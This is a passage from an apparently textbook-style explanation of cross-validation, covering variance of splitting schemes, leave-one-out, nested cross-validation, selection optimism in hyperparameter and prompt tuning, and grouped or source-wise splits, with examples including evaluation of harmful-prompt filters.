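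The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals missed the error of the model fitted to the whole sample, in selected experiments by Bates and colleagues. The ideal miss rate is 10%.

| Data | Samples | Ten-fold | Single 80:20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, logistic regression, 20 inputs | 100 | 14% | 20% |
| Simulated, sparse logistic regression, 1,000 inputs | 90 | 28% | 16% |
| Simulated, sparse logistic regression, 1,000 inputs | 200 | 21% | 13% |
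| Simulated, sparse linear regression, 500 inputs | 100 | 27% | 15% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 50 | 24% | 34% |
| Crime rates in US communities | 100 | 17% | 25% |
| Radar images of corn and oats | 100 | 12% | 19% |

For the real datasets, the true error was measured on the many samples that remained after a small subsample was drawn. A single split avoids the correlation between folds, but with only 10 or 20 held-out samples its interval is unreliable for other reasons. In most of the experiments, that interval was also about twice as wide as the one from cross-validation.

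The ten-fold intervals improve with more data. For ordinary linear regression with 20 inputs, they came close to the right coverage at about 400 samples. Bates and colleagues also propose wider intervals based on nested cross-validation, which runs a second cross-validation inside each training set. These intervals missed between 5% and 14% of the time across their main experiments, but needed about 1,000 times as many model fits.

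### Two roles for every sample

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, explain where the variance comes from. Each sample affects the measured error once through its own held-out loss and again through the models it helps train. Let $v_i$ be sample $i$'s share of all the held-out losses, and $w_i$ its share of all the training use. Both sets of weights sum to 1. For any random scheme that always trains on the same number of samples, the variance is exactly

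$$\sigma_V^2\,\mathbb E\sum_i v_i^2+\sigma_T^2\,\mathbb E\sum_i w_i^2+2\gamma\,\mathbb E\sum_i v_iw_i+\text{joint effects}.$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ measures how much the expected loss differs between samples, $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much samples differ in their effect on the error of models trained on them, and $\gamma$ is the covariance between a sample's expected loss and that effect. The joint effects come from combinations of two or more samples. O'Connell and Speiser expand these effects in the same way, and for many smooth methods they become negligible as $n$ grows.

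An average with unequal weights is noisier than one with equal weights. In $k$-fold cross-validation, every sample contributes one held-out loss and helps train $k-1$ models, so all the weights equal $1/n$ and the first three terms add up to $(\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma)/n$. No other scheme with the same training size can make them smaller.

Monte Carlo splitting leaves the weights to chance. If each of $S$ splits holds out a share $q$ of the data, the uneven weights add

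$$\frac{1}{nS}\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\sigma_V^2+\frac{q}{1-q}\sigma_T^2-2\gamma\right).$$

Ten random 90:10 splits and ten-fold cross-validation both train ten models, each on 90% of the data, but with random splits each sample has a 35% chance of never being held out. If the two training terms are negligible, using random splits instead of cross-validation adds $0.9\,\sigma_V^2/n$ to the variance, nearly doubling it. With 100 random splits, the increase falls to 9%.

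The bootstrap's out-of-bag error has a similar penalty. The factor in front of $\sigma_V^2$ is $0.632/0.368\approx1.7$, compared with 9 for 90:10 splits, so ten resamples add about 17%. The theory doesn't cover the .632 rule, because that rule includes losses on samples that the model trained on.

Extra splits can remove only the noise that comes from the random choice of split. Afendras and Markatou write the variance of Monte Carlo splitting with $S$ splits as $C+(V-C)/S$, where $V$ is the variance of the result from one split and $C$ is the covariance between the results from two. $C$ remains however large $S$ becomes, because all the splits reuse one dataset. Repeated $k$-fold cross-validation has the same limit, and it starts with less split noise.

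### Does leave-one-out have a high variance?

Textbooks often warn that leave-one-out cross-validation gives error estimates with high variance. Berrar repeats the standard argument that the $n$ training sets are practically identical, so the fitted models tend to make the same errors.

O'Connell and Speiser reply that overlap between training sets accounts for only part of the covariance between losses. With two folds, the two training sets have no samples in common, but half of all pairs of losses come from the same fitted model. The shared training data gives each of those pairs a covariance of about $2\sigma_T^2/n$ and gives the other pairs none. Under leave-one-out, nearly every pair has a covariance of about $\sigma_T^2/n$, so the average is the same. The terms in $\gamma$ balance in the same way, so the variance does not depend on $k$, apart from terms that shrink faster than $1/n$.

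This result requires the joint effects to be negligible and the influences of individual samples to stabilize as training sets grow. The training procedure must also depend only on the training set it receives. A penalty chosen for the size of the full dataset violates this condition because it is relatively stronger on smaller training sets.

Leave-one-out, which has no randomness in its splits, does better on the smaller terms. It has the smallest variance of any $k$-fold scheme, up to terms smaller than $1/n^2$, if the variance due to sampling the data does not rise with the size of the training set and joint effects of three or more samples are negligible. According to Afendras and Markatou, Burman found in 1989 that both the bias and the variance of $k$-fold cross-validation fall as the number of folds rises.

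The textbook warning about leave-one-out is correct for some unstable methods. Suppose the labels of 100 samples are fair coin tosses, and the model always predicts the more common label in its training set. Its true error is 50%. If the sample contains exactly 50 of each label, removing any sample leaves its label in the minority, so the model is wrong every time and the leave-one-out estimate is 100%. Such ties happen in 8% of datasets and raise the standard deviation of the estimate to 15 percentage points, compared with about 8 for ten-fold cross-validation and 5 for the average of 100 independent losses. The joint effects aren't negligible here, because near a tie the influence of one sample depends on all the others. Decision trees and methods that select a few inputs can also change abruptly when one sample is removed, so the case for leave-one-out is weaker for them.

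O'Connell and Speiser checked their theory on 100,000 simulated datasets for each sample size, using a method that predicts by averaging nearby outcomes. The measured variances ranged from 0.8% below the predictions to 6% above them. With 250 samples, the variance of the squared error fell steadily as the number of folds increased from two to 250 (leave-one-out). The method is smooth and meets the theory's conditions, so the agreement supports the mathematics but doesn't show how many commonly used methods meet those conditions.

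The order was different for the AUC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Five folds gave a lower variance than ten at every sample size. Ordinary $k$-fold cross-validation compares only cases in the same fold, so more folds mean fewer comparisons.

The theory also assumes that samples are independent and that the split is made without looking at the data. Repeated measurements of the same sample are not independent, as when Kieling and colleagues scanned soil samples twice. With Kennard-Stone selection, the split depends on the data because the held-out samples are chosen based on their inputs.

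### Estimating the variance from one dataset

An evaluator who knew $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ could calculate the variance exactly, but the held-out losses don't determine them. If the average loss is $\mu$, the square of a loss has mean $a_1+\mu^2$, the product of two losses in the same fold has mean $a_2+\mu^2$, and the product of two losses in different folds has mean $a_3+\mu^2$. These three averages depend on four unknowns, so they can't be solved for $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$. Weighting the averages by the coefficients in the variance formula gives the variance plus $\mu^2$, because the coefficients sum to 1.

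Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) prove in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for all distributions. A second, independent dataset would make an unbiased estimate possible, because the product of one loss from each dataset has mean $\mu^2$, the square of the expected loss, but an evaluator who had one would probably prefer to use it as a test set. Repeating the cross-validation on the same data does not help, because the spread between repeats reflects only the random assignment to folds and can be close to zero even when the estimate is poor.

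Biased estimators can still be useful. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, propose one for Monte Carlo splitting that allows for the choice of training set. If $s^2$ is the sample variance of the results from $S$ splits, each with $n_{\text{train}}$ training samples and $n_{\text{test}}$ held-out ones, the corrected variance of their average is

$$\left(\frac1S+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)s^2 .$$

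Suppose ten random 90:10 splits give error rates with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Treating the splits as independent gives a standard error of $4/\sqrt{10}\approx1.3$ points, while the correction gives $4\sqrt{0.1+0.111}\approx1.8$. With 100 splits and the same standard deviation, the standard errors are 0.4 and 1.4 points. Running more splits shrinks the uncorrected standard error toward zero, but the corrected one never falls below 1.3 points.

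The correction assumes that the correlation between two splits equals the share of data held out. O'Connell and Speiser show that, for smooth methods and large samples, this is right when developers report the same loss that they train the model to minimise, as when they fit a logistic regression by minimising log-loss and report the log-loss. In that case the usual standard error for $k$-fold cross-validation is right too. For other losses, such as the share of mistakes, either formula can give a result that is too small or too large. In one of their simulations, the terms the usual formula omits made up 45% of the first-order variance.

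### Choosing and reporting a scheme

If holding out a few thousand samples leaves plenty for training, a single random test set is the best choice. Developers can then release the same model they tested, and the ordinary standard error is valid. A single test set is also the practical choice when training is too expensive to repeat.

With a few hundred samples or fewer, ten folds is a sensible default, as Berrar also suggests. With two folds, each model trains on too little data. For a stable method and a loss averaged over samples, more folds are usually a better use of spare computing time than repeats. For an unstable method, repeated ten-fold cross-validation is a more cautious choice than leave-one-out.

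Running both five and ten folds is a quick check for training-size bias. If error at training size $t$ has the form $a+b/t$, the excess error remaining at ten folds is 0.8 times the difference between the two results. In the regression example, the difference averages 0.049, which gives an estimated excess of 0.039, compared with a true excess of 0.037. On a single small dataset the difference is noisy, so it is better for judging whether the bias matters than for correcting the estimate.

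A reader needs to know the size of the training sets, the number of folds and repeats, whether the developer retrained the model afterwards, and how the evaluator calculated the error bar. A report could say, "Ten-fold cross-validation on 500 samples, run once with random folds, gave an average error of 12% for models trained on 450 samples. We retrained the released model on all 500. We calculated the standard error of 1.5 points as if the 500 losses were independent, so it may be too small."

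## Choosing model complexity by cross-validation

A developer can cross-validate several settings and keep the one with the lowest measured error. The settings usually control model complexity, such as the number of input variables in a regression or the strength of a penalty on large weights. Machine-learning researchers call them hyperparameters, because the developer fixes them before training starts. This mostly works well, but the chosen setting's measured error is usually lower than its error on new data.

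### How error varies with complexity

Take the earlier linear regression again, with 100 samples, 20 input variables and a noise variance of 1. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, and the squared true weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. A developer who uses only the first $p$ variables omits signal with a total variance of about $2^{1-p}$, which acts as extra noise. If the inputs follow a normal distribution, the average error on new samples is

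$$\left(1+2^{1-p}\right)\frac{99}{99-p}.$$

The first factor falls as variables are added, while the second rises because the model has more weights to estimate from the same data.

| Variables used | Average training error | Average error on new samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.12 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.25 |

Training error keeps falling as variables are added, but the error on new samples is lowest at seven variables. The other 13 affect the outcome so weakly that estimating their weights from 100 samples adds more error than it removes. With 1,000 samples, the best number rises to ten. In practice, developers don't know the true weights, so they use cross-validation to estimate the right-hand column.

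### The one-standard-error rule

Error curves are often flat near their minimum. In the example, any number of variables from five to ten gives an error within 3% of the best, so noise can easily determine which setting has the lowest measured error.

Suppose five settings, ordered from simplest to most complex, have cross-validated errors of 24, 19, 17.5, 17.0 and 17.2%, each with a standard error of 1.2 points. The fourth has the lowest error. The one-standard-error rule adds the standard error to this minimum, giving a threshold of 18.2%, and picks the simplest setting with an error at or below that threshold. This is the third setting, at 17.5%, because the first two have errors above 18.2%.

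The rule suits developers who want a simpler model unless there is clear evidence that a more complex one is more accurate. It isn't a proper test of the difference between two settings, because their errors are measured on the same samples and tend to rise and fall together. If the losses of two settings have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is $1.2\sqrt{2(1-0.9)}\approx0.54$ points. A setting with an error of 18.1% would then pass the rule despite being two of these standard errors worse than the best setting. A developer who cares only about accuracy may prefer the setting with the lowest error.

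### Estimating an error and choosing a setting

According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the statistician Mervyn Stone was the first to clearly distinguish between using cross-validation to choose a model and using it to assess one. The best cross-validation scheme for choosing a model may not be the best for assessing it.

Two-fold cross-validation in the regression example trains each model on only 50 of the 100 samples. Its average error is lowest, at 1.175, with six variables. That is a poor estimate of the lowest error achievable with all 100 samples, which it exceeds by 7.5%. But a six-variable model retrained on all the data has an average error of 1.098, less than 0.5% above the best. A bias that affects all settings similarly does little harm to the choice of setting, as with Kennard-Stone splits.

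An unbiased error estimate can still lead to a bad choice of model if it is noisy. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, trained a classifier with two hyperparameters on a fixed set of 256 samples, then tuned it on 100 validation sets of 64 samples each. Averaged over the validation sets, the measured errors closely matched the true ones at every setting. But tuning on individual validation sets produced models ranging from far too simple to far too complex. With validation sets of 256 samples, the chosen settings clustered more tightly around the best one.

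When choosing between settings, the noise in the differences between their measured errors matters most. In simulations of linear regression, Breiman and Spector (1992) found five-fold cross-validation better than leave-one-out both for choosing among subsets of variables and for evaluating them. This is consistent with leave-one-out's low variance for smooth methods, because variable selection is not smooth.

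### Does leave-one-out choose models that are too large?

In 1993, the statistician Jun Shao proved that leave-one-out can keep choosing linear models with unnecessary variables however much data there is. Suppose two models both include every variable that matters, but the larger one also includes a useless variable. Fitting the extra weight reduces the sum of squared training errors by about $\sigma^2Z^2$, where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. If the evaluator averages over many random splits, each with $t$ of the $n$ samples in training, the larger model has the lower measured error in large samples when

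$$Z^2>1+\frac{n}{t}.$$

For leave-one-out, the right-hand side is about 2, so cross-validation selects the larger model about 16% of the time. Holding out half the samples reduces this probability to 8%, and holding out 90% reduces it to 0.1%. Only the ratio $n/t$ matters, so collecting more data while holding out the same share does not lower this probability. It goes to zero only if the held-out share approaches 100% as the dataset grows, while the training set also keeps growing.

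The result assumes a fixed list of linear models, at least one of which contains all the relevant variables. *An Asymptotic Theory for Linear Model Selection* (Shao, 1997) later classified selection procedures by their behaviour in large samples. One class works when a correct model of fixed size exists, while leave-one-out is better suited to problems where the truth is more complicated than any candidate model. The advice to hold out nearly all the data also doesn't apply to every flexible method. *Consistency of Cross Validation* (2008) shows that training and held-out sets of similar size can be enough if at least one of the competing methods learns at the slower rate typical of regression without a fixed formula.

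Choosing a useless variable may also do little harm to predictions, because its estimated weight is usually close to zero. With leave-one-out, each useless candidate variable adds about $0.57\,\sigma^2/n$ to the expected error, averaged over cases where it is chosen and cases where it is not. If ten useless variables are judged separately on 1,000 samples, the chance of including at least one is 82%, but the expected error rises by only about 0.6% of the noise variance.

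Holding out a larger share of the samples raises the opposite risk, that of dropping variables that matter. Consider a variable whose true weight is three standard errors from zero. Leave-one-out drops it about 6% of the time, while holding out 90% of the samples drops it about 62% of the time. Dropping it adds $9\sigma^2/n$ to the expected squared prediction error, as much as about 16 useless variables add on average under leave-one-out. Shao's result is therefore more important to a scientist who wants to know which variables matter than to a developer who only wants accurate predictions.

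### Selection optimism

Suppose a developer compares 20 settings that all have a true error of 20%, using 200 samples. Each measured error has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}}\approx0.028,$$

or 2.8 points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages $-1.87$. If the 20 measurements are independent, the lowest is therefore expected near $20-1.87\times2.83\approx14.7\%$. The developer would report an error more than five points too low, although each of the 20 measurements was unbiased before the selection.

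In practice the measurements are correlated, because the developer tests every setting on the same samples. A mislabeled sample, for example, raises the measured error of nearly every setting. If each pair of measurements has correlation $\rho$, we can write each measured error as the true error plus a shared deviation and an individual one. The shared deviation averages zero, and it shifts every measured error equally, so it does not affect which setting is chosen. The optimism therefore comes only from the individual deviation, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times the standard error. The table gives the expected lowest measured error when every true error is 20%.

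| Settings compared | Independent | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16.7% | 18.5% | 19.3% |
| 20 | 14.7% | 17.6% | 18.8% |
| 100 | 12.9% | 16.8% | 18.4% |

Optimism is also smaller when the settings differ in quality. If one setting is far better than the rest, cross-validation selects it regardless of the noise, so its measured error is almost unbiased.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured selection optimism in their own automated model-search software. The search scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score. The optimism grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of a common bound, $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln K}$ for $K$ candidates with standard error $\sigma$. Zhang and Zhao attribute the difference to scoring all candidates on the same test samples. Part of it arises because the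 bound is loose even for independent candidates. With 20 of them, it gives 2.45 standard errors, while the true average optimism is 1.87.

Even this small bias affected the comparison with two competing systems. The software originally had the best score on 59.4% of the datasets that Zhang and Zhao later re-ran. After they moved selection to a validation set and gave all three systems equal computing time, it had the best score on 34.3%. They attribute 4.8 points of the drop to selection on the test set and most of the rest to the extra computing time their software had used.

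Optimism can be much larger in small datasets with many variables. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated at least 1,000 datasets of 40 patients, each with 6,000 gene measurements. The patients were split evenly between two classes, but the measurements were unrelated to class, so every classifier had a true error of 50%. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids, which assign a patient to the class with the nearer average profile, and 41.7% for a support vector machine. For shrunken centroids, the lowest error was below 30% in 18.5% of the datasets.

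Training on fewer samples raises the measured error, which partly offsets selection optimism. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* gives an example where the measured error was too low with 40% of the data held out and too high with 80%. The two biases would cancel somewhere in between, but where depends on the dataset, the method and the number of models compared, so an evaluator can't rely on them cancelling.

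### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes selection optimism by treating the choice of setting as part of training. With five outer folds, five inner folds and 20 settings, the procedure is:

1. Divide the data into five outer folds and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining data into five inner folds, and cross-validate all 20 settings on them.
3. Choose the setting with the lowest inner error and retrain with it on all the data outside the outer fold.
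4. Measure this model's error on the outer fold, which played no part in steps 2 and 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other outer folds, and average the five outer errors.

This takes $5\times5\times20=500$ inner fits and five refits. The five rounds may choose different settings, so they don't yield a single model to release. To get one, the developer runs ordinary cross-validation on the full dataset, which takes another 100 fits, and trains once more with the chosen setting. The nested result estimates the average error of this procedure with slightly less training data. Both the inner and outer folds should reflect the intended use, for instance by keeping all data from one source in the same fold if the model will be used on new sources.

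For shrunken centroids on the meaningless gene data, Varma and Simon's nested error estimate averaged 54.2%, compared with 37.8% without nesting. They attribute the excess over 50% to training on 39 patients instead of 40, but the expected error on this data is 50% for any training size. A more likely cause is that their outer loop left out one patient at a time from two equal classes, so the omitted patient's class was always in the minority among the remaining 39, as in the coin-toss example. For the support vector machine, they used data with ten informative genes, and the nested estimate averaged 35.3% when the true error was 32.0%.

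Cawley and Talbot measured the effect on 13 standard classification datasets, using a classifier with only two hyperparameters. They compared two procedures. The first was ten-fold cross-validation, with tuning repeated inside each fold. The second, a common shortcut, was to tune once on all the data and then cross-validate with the chosen settings fixed. The shortcut gave a lower error on all 13 datasets. The median difference was 0.2 percentage points, and the largest was 1.2, on breast cancer data (26.3% against 27.5%). These differences are small but often as large as those between competing classifiers.

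They also found that the bias can favour one method over another. In a protocol widely used at the time, researchers tuned on the first five of 100 random splits and used the median settings for all 100. When one classifier was tuned this way and two others were tuned properly, the first appeared significantly better, although all three performed about equally when tuned properly. Using the protocol for all three didn't solve the problem, because the classifiers with the noisiest tuning benefited most.

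*BRIDGE* (2026) lists two alternatives to nesting: statistical methods that adjust for how the winning model was selected, and cross-fitting, which uses separate data for choosing a model and evaluating it.

### When nesting is unnecessary

Nesting matters less to someone who only wants to pick a good classifier. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared nested and ordinary ("flat") cross-validation on 115 two-class datasets. They split each dataset in half six times, each time using one half to tune and choose among classification algorithms and the other to measure the chosen algorithm's accuracy.

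Flat and nested cross-validation chose the same algorithm 71% of the time when choosing among the three that did best overall, and 62% of the time when choosing among 12. When they disagreed, the two chosen algorithms usually had similar accuracy. Wainer and Cawley judged similarity against a threshold. For each chosen algorithm, they calculated the difference between nested cross-validation's estimate and the accuracy measured on the other half of the data, and they used the smaller difference as the threshold. On average, the accuracy difference between the two chosen algorithms was 0.4 points below this threshold. The choice of algorithm still mattered, because always using random forests, the best algorithm on average, lost more accuracy than the threshold.

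Wainer and Cawley tested algorithms with at most three hyperparameters each, and they are less confident that their result holds when some algorithms have many more. Flat cross-validation ranked gradient boosting first on average, while nested cross-validation ranked it third. Gradient boosting had one more hyperparameter than either of its two closest rivals, which probably gave it more room to fit noise. Wainer and Cawley therefore don't recommend flat cross-validation to researchers who want to show that one algorithm is better than another. Their result also doesn't make the winner's flat cross-validation error a fair estimate to report.

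### Overfitting the validation set

A long hyperparameter search can make the chosen model worse and its reported error too low. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 datasets of 64 samples and tuned a classifier on each by gradually adjusting its hyperparameters to reduce the cross-validated error. On average, that error fell throughout the search, but the true error began to rise after about 30–40 steps.

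Tuning more hyperparameters creates more opportunity to fit noise in the cross-validation error. On the 13 standard datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared a classifier that used one scale for all input variables with a version that had a separate scale for each. Setting all the scales equal recovers the simpler version, so with perfect tuning the flexible one could never do worse. In practice, the flexible version was significantly better on only one dataset and significantly worse on most of them. On heart disease data, its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version, even though its leave-one-out squared error was lower.

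Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, looked for this effect in records from seven large tuning studies. At any point in a search, the current choice is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. They define overtuning as the final choice's test error minus the lowest test error of any current choice during the search. They then divide it by the largest improvement in test error over the first setting. If the test error falls from 20% to 16% during the search but the final choice has 17%, the search has lost a quarter of its gain.

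About 60% of runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their gain. In about 10%, the loss exceeded the whole gain, so the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. These shares exclude the 38.5% of runs whose test score never improved by more than 0.001, because dividing by a tiny gain gives meaningless results. This may hide some failures, since it excludes any run that never improved on the first setting but ended with a worse one.

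Schneider and colleagues analysed one of the studies in more detail. Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation reduced the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single validation set, and having 5,000 samples instead of 500 reduced them by 47%. The odds of overtuning were five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible tree-based method, as for a simple linear model with a penalty on its weights. They also cite an earlier study in which keeping a separate set just for the final choice made the chosen models worse, because it left less data for tuning.

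Tuning on the test set may do much less harm when the benchmark is large and the search is modest. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks to compare tuning on a validation set with tuning directly on the test set. Each search tried 30 settings. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, both methods gave the same test accuracy in 48% of searches, nearly always because they led to the same setting. On MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases with fewer samples, the accuracies matched in only 13% of searches. Tuning on the test set significantly inflated accuracy on every task, but rankings barely changed when all the models were tuned that way.

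Fregonara and colleagues call the inflation from test-set tuning relatively benign, partly because its average was smaller than the standard deviation between repeated runs for 20 of the 24 model-task pairs in their main results. That comparison understates the problem for anyone who averages many runs, because averaging reduces the noise but not the bias. The stable rankings are good evidence that test-set tuning can still select good models, but they don't justify reporting the winning score as the accuracy to expect on new data.

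### Checkpoints, prompts and thresholds

Selection optimism arises whenever a developer picks the best of several scores, even if nobody calls it tuning. During training, developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the lowest validation error. *GeNeX* (2026) counts $N\times q$ looks at the validation set when a developer trains $N$ models and checks each one $q$ times. Twenty training runs with 50 checkpoints each give 1,000 looks. The optimism is smaller than it would be for 1,000 independent models, because neighbouring checkpoints mostly make the same mistakes.

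Fregonara and colleagues document this practice in RoBERTa, a widely used 2019 language model. Its published code for GLUE, the collection of language tasks that includes MRPC, kept only the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, and the developers reported results on the same validation set. GLUE's test labels are secret, so the public validation set is a convenient substitute for a test set.

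Developers of newer language models often choose among prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly rewrites its own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions from its current instructions and four examples of its failures. The system scored them on a selection set that it reused in every round, and the study measured each version's real performance on a separate set of 600 questions. In nine experimental settings, with selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the best version's measured advantage exceeded its real one by about as much as a simple noise model implied.

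The size of the effect is easy to calculate if the true accuracies of the prompts follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ and each measured accuracy has independent, normally distributed noise with standard error $e$. On average, the share of the winner's measured advantage over the average prompt that is real equals

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}.$$

Suppose the prompts' true accuracies are around 50%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 64 questions, the standard error of each measured accuracy is 6.25 points. The best of four prompts would appear 6.8 points better than average, but only about 9% of that advantage, or 0.6 points, would be real. With 256 questions, the apparent advantage would be 3.8 points and the real one 1.1. Scoring all the prompts on the same questions reduces the noise in the comparison, so the real share is usually higher than in these examples.

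Readers of language model leaderboards face the same problem. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) simulated two models with true success rates of 50% and 50.5% on 500 tasks, with independent results. The difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the weaker model comes out ahead more than 40% of the time. With true rates of 50% and 60%, the weaker model would almost never win. The paper's correction reduced the inflation of the winning score, but models as close as the simulated pair remained hard to rank.

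A classifier's threshold is also a setting. Suppose a filter scores each message for how harmful it looks and blocks everything above a threshold. The developer has 40 harmful validation messages and sets the threshold just low enough to block all of them, so the measured miss rate is zero. A new harmful message from the same population is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 41 scores, and the filter misses it if it ranks last, so the expected miss rate is $1/41$, or 2.4%. If the developer instead lets two of the 40 messages through, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the expected rate is $3/41$, or 7.3%. To get an unbiased estimate, the developer needs a second sample of harmful messages that had no influence on the threshold.

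## Splitting by group, source or time

A random split gives a fair estimate of error when the samples are independent. Many datasets contain groups of related samples, such as several recordings of one person, paraphrases of one prompt, measurements from neighbouring fields, or successive versions of one programming task. Random splitting usually puts samples from the same group in both the training and held-out sets. The model can then get held-out samples right because it trained on related ones, which is a form of leakage.

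### How near-copies lower the measured error

Suppose 40% of the held-out items have near-copies in the training set. The model errs on 2% of those items and on 20% of the rest, so its measured error is

$$0.4\times2\%+0.6\times20\%=12.8\%.$$

If every case in deployment comes from a new family, the deployment error is about 20%, and the random split has understated it by more than a third. (This assumes that the items with near-copies would have been as hard as the rest if their copies had not been in training.)

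Leakage can also hide differences between models. A second model that errs on 5% of the items with near-copies and 18% of the rest also has a measured error of 12.8%, although it makes fewer mistakes on new families than the first.

Even small families of related samples can cause this leakage. With five random folds, a held-out sample that belongs to a pair has its partner in training about 80% of the time, and one that belongs to a trio has at least one relative there 96% of the time. With ten folds these figures rise to 90% and 99%, and with leave-one-out every relative is always in training. Using more folds makes this kind of leakage worse, and repeating the cross-validation does not help. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, a tutorial for biomedical researchers, warn that repeating a wrong split gives a stable estimate of the wrong quantity.

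How much a model gains from training on records related to the test data depends on what those records have in common. Hornung and colleagues simulated clustered data and compared random cross-validation with cross-validation that kept each cluster in one fold. When all the inputs varied freely within clusters, random cross-validation gave a slightly lower error with ten clusters but not with 50. The gap was considerable in many settings where one input had the same value throughout a cluster, as family income does within a household. Such an input identifies the cluster, so the model can probably learn a cluster's typical outcome from the members it trains on.

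### The same models under random and grouped splits

Three studies scored the same models both ways. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (2026) tested models that recognise people's activities from motion sensors. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026) tested models that detect leukaemia in images. *Refnd* (2026) tested models that predict how strongly peptides, which are short chains of amino acids, act against microbes. A perfect model would score 1 on each measure.

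| Data | Kept together | Model | Measure | Random | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Person | Neural network | F1, averaged over classes | 0.967 | 0.935 |
| Leukaemia | Patient | LightGBM | AUC | 0.920 | 0.880 |
| Leukaemia | Patient | Support vector machine | AUC | 0.916 | 0.878 |
| Peptides | Similar sequences | Linear | Correlation | 0.599 | about 0.51 |
| Peptides | Similar sequences | Neural network | Correlation | 0.664 | about 0.51 |

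On the activity data, the drop of 0.032 nearly doubled the distance from a perfect score. The first two studies used cross-validation, which holds out every sample once under either scheme, so easier test samples can't explain their gaps. Both leukaemia models worked from fixed image features. The study suggests that networks trained on the images themselves would show a larger gap, because they could memorise a patient's particular texture, but did not test this.

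In the peptide study, the neural network's lead over the linear model largely disappeared when similar sequences were kept in the same set. Within a random split, both models did much better on peptides that closely resembled ones in the training data. A researcher who saw only the random split would have concluded that the neural network was clearly better for new peptide families.

### Harmful-prompt filters on unfamiliar datasets

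Safety classifiers have the same problem when developers build them from multiple public datasets. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a workshop paper from the security company Zenity, Fomin (2026) tested filters that separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. Each filter was a logistic regression on a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. The data contained about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, two of which Fomin merged.

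With the language model Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave an AUC of 0.996, while holding out one whole dataset at a time for testing gave 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two methods ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Part of the fall may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained filters to get the lower figure, since a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in each. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too. On harmless office e-mails from the Enron company, the false-alarm rate was 0.8% when other Enron e-mails were in training and 17.4% when none were. The same change raised the error on jayavibhav, a mixed dataset, from 5.5% to 30.9%, but on safeguard only from 2.1% to 3.3%. The two figures in each pair come from somewhat different samples of the dataset, which could account for the 1.2-point gap on safeguard but matters little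 for the gaps of 17 and 25 points.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a filter that picks up a dataset's formatting can often infer the label from it. Fomin trained another classifier on the same activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time. The shortcut was therefore available, but this doesn't prove that the filters used it. A gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets with both kinds of prompt. In a related filter, removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUC, and Fomin does not claim that these features cause the gap.

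### How to make the splits

Baygin and colleagues advise deciding what will be new in deployment, such as a record, a person, a device or a hospital, before choosing any split. Software such as *bioLeak* (2026) can then build the folds around that unit.

For grouped folds:

1. Give each sample a group label, such as the person it came from or the original prompt behind a paraphrase. If there are no labels, link all pairs of samples that are more similar than some threshold, and treat each chain of linked samples as a group.
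2. Assign whole groups to folds at random, keeping the folds as equal in size and class mix as the groups allow.
3. For each fold, train on the other folds and measure the error on this one. Training includes scaling the inputs, selecting variables and tuning.

Leave-one-source-out validation holds out each source, such as a hospital or a public dataset, in turn. The evaluator should first remove duplicates across sources, since the same prompt may appear in several collections. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors done this way, with the same alarm threshold for every held-out dataset. Evaluators should report each source's error as well as the average, because the average error over four hospitals does little to predict the error at a fifth.

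For spatial data, Hornung and colleagues describe dividing the map into blocks and holding out one block at a time. The evaluator can also discard the samples in a buffer strip around the held-out block, so that no training sample lies just across the boundary.

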